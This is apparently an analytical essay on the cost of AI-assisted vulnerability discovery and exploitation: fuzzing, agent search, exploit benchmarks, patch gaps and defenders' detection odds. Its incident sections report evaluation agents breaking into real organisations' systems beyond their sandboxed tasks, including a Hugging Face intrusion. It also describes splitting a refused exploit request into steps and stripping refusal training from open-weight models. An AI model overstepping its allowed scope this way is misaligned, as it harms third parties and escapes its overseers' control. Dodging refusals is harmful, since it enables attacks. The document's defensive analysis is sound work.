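The larger run cost $3,264, or about five cents per core-hour. At that price, Böhme's week of fuzzing on the image library would cost about $9 on a single core. Each attempt is cheap enough that an attacker can accept a very small chance of success, but not one that is effectively zero.

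Team Atlanta then added language-model agents. One agent reads the code and writes inputs meant to reach a dangerous operation, such as running a system command. Another starts from the inputs that reach it and tries to trigger the flaw. Every attempt, including the failures, goes to the fuzzer, which may turn an input that nearly worked into one that does. The best version triggered 41 of the 54 flaws, and seven flaws in the benchmark were triggered only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together.

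The improvement did not require an expensive model. With the open-source model GLM-5, the system triggered 35 flaws for $392, about an eighth of the cost of the large fuzzing run. The comparison may somewhat overstate the agents' advantage, because Team Atlanta had built the system for the contest that supplied 20 of the flaws, and the team had planted another 15 itself.

### How an AI agent searches for flaws

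An agent can also search for vulnerabilities without a conventional fuzzer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model in the spring of 2026. The process begins with a container, an isolated environment that holds the program and its source code and has no internet connection.

The model first rates each source file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file of fixed constants gets a 1, and one that handles data from the internet might get a 5. Many agents then work in parallel, starting with the most promising files. Each agent receives little more than a request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats. At the end it reports either no bug or a bug with an input that demonstrates it.

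A final agent reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and important. This removes reports that are technically correct but describe problems almost nobody would encounter. Giving each agent a different file also makes the attempts more varied. Carlini and colleagues explain that the agents might otherwise find the same bug hundreds of times.

About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, so someone looking only for that flaw would have had to budget for the whole search. The runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was below $1,000.

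At Team Atlanta's price for fuzzing, the $20 spent on an average OpenBSD run would buy roughly two billion random inputs. An agent can still be the better purchase because it may find flaws that fuzzing misses. Developers and researchers had fuzzed the video program FFmpeg heavily for years, yet Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in it. Triggering the flaw requires a video frame with a structure that ordinary videos never have. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found other important flaws. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the 16-year-old flaw critical and think it would be difficult to exploit.

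A broader test shows how often single attempts fail. Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where outside data enters a program) in about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control over what the program does next).

| Model | Grades 1 and 2 | Grades 3 and 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
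| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

More than nine in ten of Mythos Preview's runs produced no crash, and only about one in 700 reached the top grade. Offline, those failed runs only cost money. All ten programs that Mythos Preview took over were fully patched, and most had presumably been through years of fuzzing.

The agents can also work without source code. Mythos Preview reconstructed plausible source code from compiled programs, searched it for flaws and checked the suspected flaws against the original programs, all offline. Anthropic used this method to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, so keeping source code secret doesn't prevent offline search if the attacker can get a copy of the program.

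Carlini and colleagues give total findings and total costs, but no curve of discoveries over time, so α is hard to estimate for their agents. Heelan mentions that OpenAI's bug-finding project, Aardvark, found more and better bugs as it used more tokens. This is consistent with slowly declining returns, but also with Böhme and Falk's law, under which returns decline much faster.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

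Crashing a program is usually much easier than taking control of it. Heelan tested AI agents on the harder task, using a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. He built the agents on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set six scenarios with different protections and goals, and gave each agent ten runs. The agents produced over 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 solved four.

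Most solutions took less than an hour, and a run that used its full allowance on Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The successful run on the hardest task took just over three hours and cost about $50, but Heelan was running four agents at once, so he puts the real cost nearer $150. As the tasks got harder, he could keep finding solutions by spending more, and his budget became the limit before the models did.

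Success rates can change quickly from one model to the next. Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, all since patched. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the test based on Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, gives the number of attempts as 250, five for each of 50 types of crash, so the success rates were 0.8% and 72.4%.

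At those rates, an attacker working offline would need about 125 attempts per exploit with the older model and fewer than two with the newer one. The older model would be slow but still usable. The difference between the models would matter far more to an attacker with only one chance.

Many of the 181 exploits used the same flaws, however. When Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 4.4%. The count of 181 therefore greatly overstates how many separate ways into Firefox the model had found, and an attacker gains little from exploiting the same flaw again.

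Xiao and colleagues measured consistency in their N-day study. For each of 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, they gave three models the patch and asked for an input that crashed the unpatched version but not the patched one. Each model made 50 attempts per flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 50 attempts for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

Fifty successes in 50 attempts on a flaw suggest a success rate of at least 94%, at the 95% confidence level. Retries add almost nothing for such flaws, because the first attempt nearly always works. They help most with flaws of intermediate difficulty.

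These 50-attempt trials measured crashes, not exploits. In a separate test with three attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws and full exploits for 8, while Opus 4.8 produced crashes for 11 and exploits for 2. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.

In the Windows part of the study, Mythos Preview produced crashes for 18 of 21 flaws for about $2,200, or $120 each. Its exploits for 8 of the flaws gave it complete control of the machine and cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, roughly 16 times as much as a crash.

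### Larger exploit tests

Two benchmarks from 2026 test exploit building on a larger scale. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic's models did on both. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It divides exploit building into 16 capabilities and checks each automatically, so researchers can see how far a failed attempt got. Across the trials, Mythos Preview ran code of its choice in the V8 process for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this for any of the flaws with the standard tools.

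The other benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. According to *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced it, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8, and the rest involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each task hides a randomly generated secret that an agent can read only by breaking in, and another AI agent checks whether the first used the intended flaw. Given two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

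Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a route other than the specified flaw. The benchmark does not count those 69 as successes, but they would be useful to an attacker, who can search a local copy for any flaw that works. An attacker therefore has a better chance of success than a test of one specified flaw would suggest.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Agents attacked local simulations of 12 contracts that real thieves had exploited in 2026, with eight attempts at each. The researchers judged each attempt by how much simulated money it took. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

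Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an outside comparison that combines several benchmarks, also finds a large jump between models in the ability to exploit flaws. The jump was hard to see on older benchmarks because the best models already scored close to the maximum.

### Which protections the tests left out

A successful exploit in one of these tests may be only part of a real attack, because several of the tests ran with protections switched off or without the software around the target.

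| Test | Target | Protections removed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Heelan | QuickJS | None removed; Heelan added several |
| Carlini and colleagues, Firefox | JavaScript engine in a test setup imitating one browser process | The browser's process sandbox and other layers of defence |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Standalone version of the JavaScript engine | The protections that the full browser adds around the engine |
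| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Windows Server on a virtual machine | No kernel protections reported as removed, but the agent already had an ordinary user account |
| Cheng and colleagues, ExploitBench | V8, with its own internal sandbox switched on | The rest of the browser |
| Cheng and colleagues, ExploitGym | Ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Protections such as V8's internal sandbox and the kernel's random memory layout |

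A browser's process sandbox confines the code that handles a web page, so an attacker who takes over the JavaScript engine still can't control the whole computer. The 181 Firefox exploits did not have to escape this sandbox, but Mythos Preview has also written a browser exploit that escaped such sandboxes by combining four flaws. Heelan's test is limited by its use of QuickJS, which is at least ten times simpler than the engines in Chrome and Firefox.

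Even with every protection switched on, some targets are much harder to exploit than others. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and built an exploit that gave a remote attacker complete control, with no human help after the initial request. On Linux, several thousand scans found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model couldn't exploit any of them because of the kernel's layered defences. Its only successful Linux exploits required an existing account on the machine, and nearly a dozen of them combined two to four flaws.

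FreeBSD was the easier target partly because its kernel lacks some protections by default, as *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) also notes. In that study, Opus 4.6 still needed a human expert's help at critical steps when working on a hardened Linux kernel. The agent tried known approaches one by one and found each unsuitable only when it failed, whereas the expert could rule them out in advance. Mythos Preview, a stronger model, built Linux exploits without such help, although none were remote.

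Agents working on a local copy can reasonably learn from failed attempts. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) introduces a benchmark designed around this process, with 45 tasks based on 40 known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. Agents attempt an exploit, inspect the failure and fix the exploit.

Protections like these make an offline attempt less likely to succeed, but they don't make failure more dangerous for the attacker, who can keep trying with enough money. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that only make exploit building tedious to lose much of their value, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to remain useful.

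### Newer models

AI models' ability to find flaws has not improved at the same pace as their ability to exploit them. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Opus 5 that the model is better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. An attacker with such a model may find more flaws than they can exploit.

Claude Mythos 5.1, released after Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, is at most a small step forward in general capability. In Anthropic's system card, it scores 162.0 on an index that combines many benchmarks, against 160.7 for Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5, with widely overlapping margins of error. The evaluation group METR tested it on AI research rather than hacking, and found it especially strong on tasks with clear measures of success and plenty of objective feedback, but weaker on tasks that required more judgement. Exploit building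 also provides objective feedback, since each attempt can be run and checked.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the field up to November 2026, concludes that agents can find and confirm vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention and as accurately as an expert. In some evaluations, the agents also chose the software themselves.

### Flaws that no verifier recognises

Most of these results involve memory errors, for which automatic checking works unusually well. Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found using AddressSanitizer, and all of them were real.

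A logic flaw is a gap between what a program does and what its designers meant it to do, such as a login page that lets someone in without a password. The program doesn't crash or misuse memory, so neither a fuzzer nor AddressSanitizer detects the flaw. Mythos Preview found many such flaws, including several complete login bypasses, because it could often work out what the code was supposed to do. But Carlini and colleagues couldn't confirm these findings as reliably as memory errors, which they could confirm almost perfectly.

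Without an automatic check, whoever reads the bug reports has to weed out the false ones. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes AI-generated bug reports as mostly a nuisance to open-source developers until a few months earlier. Disproving a plausible but wrong report is slow, even though producing one takes almost no effort. An attacker searching for logic flaws has the same problem with its own agents' reports.

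Another model can check the reports, but even a fairly accurate checker may approve many false ones. *SoK* cites a test on fixes for real vulnerabilities in which a language-model judge agreed with a careful human reader 85% of the time. Suppose a checker is right about 85% of reports of logic flaws, whether they are genuine or false, and one report in ten is genuine. Out of 1,000 reports, it would approve 85 of the 100 genuine ones and 135 of the 900 false ones, so 61% of the approved reports would be false.

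This problem gets worse as the search continues, because real flaws become rarer while agents can keep producing false reports indefinitely. If only one report in 100 were genuine, about 95% of the reports approved by the same checker would be wrong. A long search with AddressSanitizer mainly requires more computing per discovery, but one with an unreliable checker also requires more human work.

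An attacker can sometimes build a verifier for a particular kind of logic flaw. To test for a login bypass, it could place a secret behind the login page on its own copy and see whether an agent can read it. Jazzer has built-in checks for several flaws that don't involve memory errors, such as inputs that make a program run an attacker's commands. Such checks work only if someone can state in advance what the program must never do.

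Offline testing requires a copy of the target that runs. Many web applications exist only on their owners' servers, and outsiders cannot obtain the code or the rules about who may do what. An attacker who suspects a logic flaw in such an application may have to test for it on the live system.

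## The costs of offline work and what carries over to a real target

A failed attempt on a copy doesn't alert the target, but the attacker still pays for it. The most obvious expense is computing, which often costs little. On the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, security researcher Niels Provos describes an open-source system that guides AI agents through a vulnerability search. One search of a moderately sized codebase cost about $30 with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and $150 with Opus 4.6.

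Hard targets can cost far more. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a study in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built exploits for web browsers. Each working Firefox exploit cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A Russian-language news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), says the researchers also spent about $100,000 on Chrome without success. An attacker working on a copy can cap such losses only by setting a spending limit and keeping to it.

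### Sorting real findings from false ones

Checking the results can cost much more than producing them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, express the cost of one confirmed flaw as, in simplified notation,

(G + H)/(N × s),

where G is the cost of generating N reports, H is the cost of checking them, and s is the share that prove genuine.

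Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from Contrast Security, a security software vendor. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. If one finding in ten were genuine, each confirmed flaw would cost about $360, including less than a dollar for the scan.

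Half an hour may be too low an estimate. Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, says each report takes hours to days to assess.

An attacker has an easier job than a maintainer, though, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw and can discard every report that lacks a working demonstration. A maintainer who ignores a report may leave users exposed. Provos designed his system around a similar rule, counting a suspected flaw only after the agents have triggered it by running code. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, nevertheless thinks attackers probably face the same bottleneck as defenders. This seems most likely for logic flaws, which often have no automatic check.

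Human time can be a significant cost even when the model does nearly all the work. In a test described in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40. The test also took 20 minutes of a person's attention, which would cost about $24 at the hourly rate in the Contrast Security example.

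### Monitoring and open-weight models

An attacker who uses a closed model sends instructions, and usually the code under study, to the company that runs it. That company can see the search even though the target can't. It may refuse to help, or it may ban the customer, as Anthropic did with the accounts behind an espionage campaign it detected in 2025.

In offline search, each attempt has only a small chance, q, of ending the campaign. If each attempt against a live target has a 1% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of leading to a permanent ban, the attacker succeeds at most 91% of the time. However, a banned attacker may be able to open another account.

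Refusals also slow the work. Provos wanted a working exploit to confirm how serious one flaw was, but the hosted Claude model refused to build it. He split the task into seven steps, and the model completed two before refusing again.

An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, removes this obstacle if attackers run it on their own hardware. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers can't reliably monitor or ban users of such a model, or withdraw it after release. Developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often undo that training. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks. Hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to get around the safeguards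 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, within days of its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Running a capable model privately takes powerful hardware. Provos used the open-weight model GLM 5.1 on Z.ai's servers after finding that a smaller model couldn't run his system. If an attacker did the same, the host could still see their work.

An attacker who gives up closed models also loses some capability. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A full-length run cost about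 $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their estimates don't establish that the gap is growing. Lyptus Research estimated it at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

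Such estimates depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap in general ability by almost a factor of two. But Kumari reports that on one exploit benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a closed model announced only four months earlier.

An attacker who waits about half a year can expect to run a model as capable as today's best closed models, without a provider monitoring its use. By then, defenders may have fixed many of the flaws those closed models can find.

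### How long a stored exploit lasts

A stored exploit can lose its value if someone else finds the flaw, a patch closes it, or the attacker reveals it by using the exploit. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of RAND, a US research organisation, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group's collection, covering 2002 to 2016.

On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before outsiders disclosed the flaw. A quarter lasted no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile.

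These figures don't fit together neatly. An average life of 6.9 years implies losing about 13% a year, and a steady loss of 5.7% a year would mean an average life of about 17 years. The 5.7% figure is a median, which gives little weight to unusually bad years, and Ablon and Bogart calculated it from a larger set of exploits than they used for the life expectancy.

If the risk is constant and the average life is m years, an exploit survives t years with probability e^(−t/m). At the historical rate, an exploit stored for six months had a 93% chance of surviving. If AI-assisted searches cut the average life to six months, that chance would fall to 37%.

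In 2026, maintainers of popular software said they were receiving repeated reports of the same flaws. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's security mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, as saying that it was pointless to keep such flaws secret while preparing a fix, because anyone with a widely available tool might find and publish the same flaw the next day.

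Controlled tests suggest that this applies mainly to the easier flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten inexpensive models could find 95 flaws that the security company AISLE had already found with AI. The best model found 65 in four passes, and the ten models together found 85. With some background on the code, every model found 21 of the flaws, mostly in web software written in JavaScript or PHP. No model found 11 others, nine of which were in C, a language common in internet infrastructure.

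David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a harder test on six systems-software flaws linked to Mythos Preview. Three models found the intended flaw in six of 54 total attempts, and all six successes involved the same two flaws. One of the models may have been older than its label suggests, because the paper calls it Claude Opus 4.7 but gives an identifier dated May 2025.

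In both studies, the researchers told the models which files to examine, so rediscovery was easier than it would be in a search of a whole program. None of David and Gervais's models found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Provos got a model to find it, but he had added the faulty code to OpenBSD himself in 1998 and directed the model to it.

Repeated scans also find some flaws much more consistently than others. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had AI models scan the same JavaScript code five times with the same instructions. Of the 158 findings that matched those of a conventional scanner, 134 appeared in all five scans. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared only once, though some of those may have been false. Familiar flaws in popular software will probably lose their value to an attacker quickly, while an obscure flaw in C code may last much longer.

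### Defenders who search first

Defenders can run the same searches on their own code, sometimes before they release it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the company fixed 22 flaws found by Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148, and 271 found by an early version of Mythos Preview in Firefox 150. Mozilla argues that attackers used to benefit from flaws that took months of expert work to find, and that they lose this advantage when machines make all flaws cheap to find. Whoever searches first also has an advantage, because further searches of the same code find fewer new flaws for the same effort.

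Flaws can be found much faster than they are fixed. The security firm Tuskira studied 1,596 verified flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects over about nine weeks in spring 2026. According to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), the search produced about 25 verified flaws a day, while maintainers visibly fixed about 1.5. About 6% had a patch when Tuskira counted, though maintainers may have fixed others quietly. Tuskira estimates that a working fix reaches a company's machines three to five months after the private report.

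Many of the people who fix vulnerabilities are already overloaded. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward programme in October 2026 after a surge in invalid reports.

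AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as a chance for defenders to prepare. The lag is 4 to 7 months, only slightly longer than Tuskira's estimate of how long it takes to deploy a fix, so a defender would have to start searching for vulnerabilities almost as soon as a new closed model became available.

Attackers can also find vulnerabilities by studying patches. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect users who are slow to update, but anyone can read the changed code. Xiao and colleagues found that Firefox fixes were public for a median of 19 days before users received them.

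Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 access to such fixes, and it built working exploits for all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each took 12 to 48 hours to build and could read a file on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. The exploits also relied on the same previously unpublished flaw to escape the browser's sandbox, so one patch could stop all six from working. Mozilla closed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

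A patch takes time to reach everyone. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's enrolled devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Some fixes never reach the released version. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses research into software whose developers fixed a flaw in the main code but not in the version people use. Attackers can still exploit these systems after the developers consider the flaw fixed.

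### Losing an exploit by using it

When an attacker uses a zero-day exploit, the victim may recover the exploit and report the flaw, which the vendor can then patch for everyone. Mozilla says software makers have long relied on this, trying to make exploits so expensive that attackers won't risk them casually. Pesoli and colleagues cite 2024 offers of $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for Chrome.

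Cheaper offline search weakens this deterrent. In the earlier example of a live attack, the attacker lost $10 per action on average when each ejection cost it $20,000. If that $20,000 was the value of the exploit, and the attacker can now build another for $2,000, it gains an average of $890 per action, even though the defender is just as likely to catch it.

Xiao and colleagues spent roughly $2,000 per Windows exploit, but a ready-to-use replacement may cost much more. Pesoli and colleagues caution that an exploit that works reliably on a test configuration may fail against a hardened target. Replacements will also become more expensive if defenders fix the easiest flaws first.

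### How much of a target an attacker can copy

| Target | What the attacker can copy | What it usually can't know without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Public encryption key | The whole mathematical problem | Whether the owner still uses the key |
| Blockchain contract | Its code, balances and stored data | Which other transactions will go through first |
| Open-source software | The source code of every version | Which version and settings the target uses |
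| Commercial device | The hardware and its software | The owner's settings and what protects the device |
| Company network | Many of the products in it | Accounts, permissions, internal connections and monitoring |
| Industrial plant | Some of the equipment | The physical process, custom controls and how operators will react |

Breaking an encryption key can be done almost entirely offline. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into two primes. PostQuantum.com reported that in September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, without contacting any target. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. After breaking a real key, an attacker would still need recorded messages to decrypt or a live system to use the key on.

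For a blockchain contract, an attacker can copy the current public state and run an exploit on the copy to see whether it makes money. David and Gervais cite a system, A1, that tests exploits this way. But the state may change before the real transaction goes through, for instance if another attacker empties the contract first.

An attacker can easily copy open-source code, but the copy doesn't show how a particular company uses the code. Tuskira advises defenders to ask whether the vulnerable code runs, who can reach it and whether existing controls block the exploit. The company can look up these answers, but an attacker may have to probe its systems to find them.

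An attacker can buy a commercial device to study offline, but Ablon and Bogart list the costs of acquiring the product, setting up a test lab and adapting the exploit to other versions. Kumari reports that researchers working with GLM-5.3 found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network-facing devices. A buyer could search for such flaws offline but would still have to guess how the target had configured its own device.

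Company networks and industrial plants are much harder to copy, because their owners have combined and configured the parts in ways that outsiders can't see. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used four zero-days in Microsoft software. An attacker could look for those on any suitable copy of Windows, but that copy wouldn't show how the plant's machinery was arranged. But Xiao and colleagues note that industrial systems often have fixed maintenance windows and are slow to receive patches, so an exploit for a plant's equipment may stay useful longer than one for a browser.

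### An exploit that works only on the copy

Suppose an attacker builds a browser exploit, using a newly published fix as a guide. The old version of the browser fails to check the length of some data. On the attacker's unpatched copy, a malicious web page uses this flaw to read a secret file. The target's browser updated itself the night before, so when it opens the same page, the new check rejects the data and the attack fails. Xiao and colleagues counted a Firefox exploit only if it failed on the patched version.

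A difference in settings can also make the exploit fail. If the target's owner has switched off the feature that contains the flaw, the exploit can't reach it even in an unpatched version. The attacker may see only that no file has arrived, and not know whether a patch, a setting or security software was the cause.

Suppose the exploit works 95% of the time on the copy. The target has a 40% chance of running the old version and, independently, a 50% chance of having the feature switched on. The exploit's chance of success on the target is then 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 19%. Perfecting it offline would raise this only to 20%.

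Repeated attempts don't help much either. If the target has the patch, every attempt fails for the same reason, so the attacker's chance of success with this exploit can't exceed 20%, however often it tries. If the attempts were independent, ten of them at 19% each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. The attacker can safely build exploits for other versions on its own machines, but it may have to probe the live system to find out which one the target needs.

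## How a failed action on a live network becomes a cost to the attacker

An attacker that cannot tell from its own copy of the software which version or settings a target uses has to test the live system, and some of those tests will fail. A failed test sets the attacker back only if the target's systems record it, the record raises an alert, a person or program examines the alert, and defenders respond before the attacker has what it wants. They might block the attacker, change stolen passwords, patch the flaw or warn other organisations.

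### From a log entry to a response

In the formulas for repeated attempts, q is the chance that one action ends the campaign. It equals the product of the chances at these four stages, each calculated only for actions that got through the previous stage. The figures in the table are invented.

| Stage | Chance at this stage | Share of all actions that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| The system records the action | 90% | 90% |
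| The record raises an alert | 30% | 27% |
| Someone examines the alert | 50% | 13.5% |
| A response comes in time | 50% | 6.75% |

Here q is about 7%, so an attacker whose actions never succeeded would last about 15 actions on average. If each action also had a 1% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance of success could not exceed 13%.

If the chance at any stage falls to zero, q does too. A company may record every action without hindering the attacker, because it has set up no alerts or nobody reads them until the attacker has left. A failed action on its network then hinders the attacker hardly more than a failure on a copy.

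Defenders gain most by improving their weakest stage. In the example, perfect recording would raise q from 6.75% to only 7.5%, whereas doubling the chance of an alert would double q to 13.5%.

An average can also hide gaps. Suppose the 90% means that nine machines in ten record everything and the tenth records nothing. An attacker can keep trying on the tenth machine until something works, while its chance of success on the others levels off at about 12%. An attacker that lands on a machine at random therefore succeeds up to 21% of the time, rather than 13%. The routers and security appliances that lack endpoint detection are gaps of this kind.

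If security software blocks an action, such as by refusing a login or killing a program, that attempt fails, but the attacker may be free to try something else. A block counts towards q only if it ends the attacker's access or leads someone to end it.

### Attacks that raised no alarm

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test that covers the first two stages. Over two weeks, the institute's staff used several frontier models to attack a staging version of their own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The staging version held no real data, but its detection systems were identical to those on the live platform. The agents began with an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and tried to gain higher permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials (passwords and digital keys).

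One model found a way to reach other users' work and data by combining five separate steps. The tokens for this cost less than £150, and those for the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the path.

A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and runs a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on credentials and unexpected network traffic. With only the basic product, q would have been zero no matter how quickly the staff responded.

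AISI does not give the share of actions that the better system flagged, so the exercise does not provide a value for q. The exercise also didn't test the later stages, because the staff were running the attack themselves. But the flagged credential attempts show that repetition itself can reveal an attacker on a monitored network.

In this exercise, the staff also had a coding agent read the platform's source code without touching the running system. This produced the most reports of serious flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, in some cases because another part of the platform already guarded against them. Probing the running system gave more conclusive results.

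Outside such exercises, evidence about unnoticed attacks is scarce, since most known intrusions are known because somebody noticed them. Some break-ins by Anthropic's models are an exception, because the company found them in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model working on a hacking exercise broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation.

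Two of the three organisations had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published the report, although a later passage says the affected organisations had noticed nothing, without excluding the third. In a September follow-up, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and said it had notified everyone affected. It did not say whether the remaining victims had noticed, so only the first two organisations are confirmed to have missed the activity.

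The attacks gave defenders a lot to notice. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Four of them, all by Claude Opus 4.7, hit the same company, where the model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's web application.

Two cases are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and at the 95% confidence level they rule out only rates above 78%. The victims were also not typical. The models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and an organisation that leaves such openings probably watches its network less closely than most. For targets like these, q may be close to zero.

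### Alerts that came too late to matter

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on the ExploitGym benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to their tasks. The platform had several layers of monitoring, which produced warnings.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The early actions were on other companies' systems. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure, according to a passage from the company's timeline that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

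Most of the actions in the Hugging Face intrusion failed, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*. The company, which sells threat intelligence, argues that the intrusion advanced because each failure set the attacker back very little and the next attempt could begin immediately.

Accounts differ on what went wrong with the alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the compromise by linking separate signals. Recorded Future agrees that the system linked them, but adds that it did not rate the result critical enough to wake the response team in time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* instead says the signals were never linked during the attack. Both later accounts say that several systems detected something and that the alert was rated too low.

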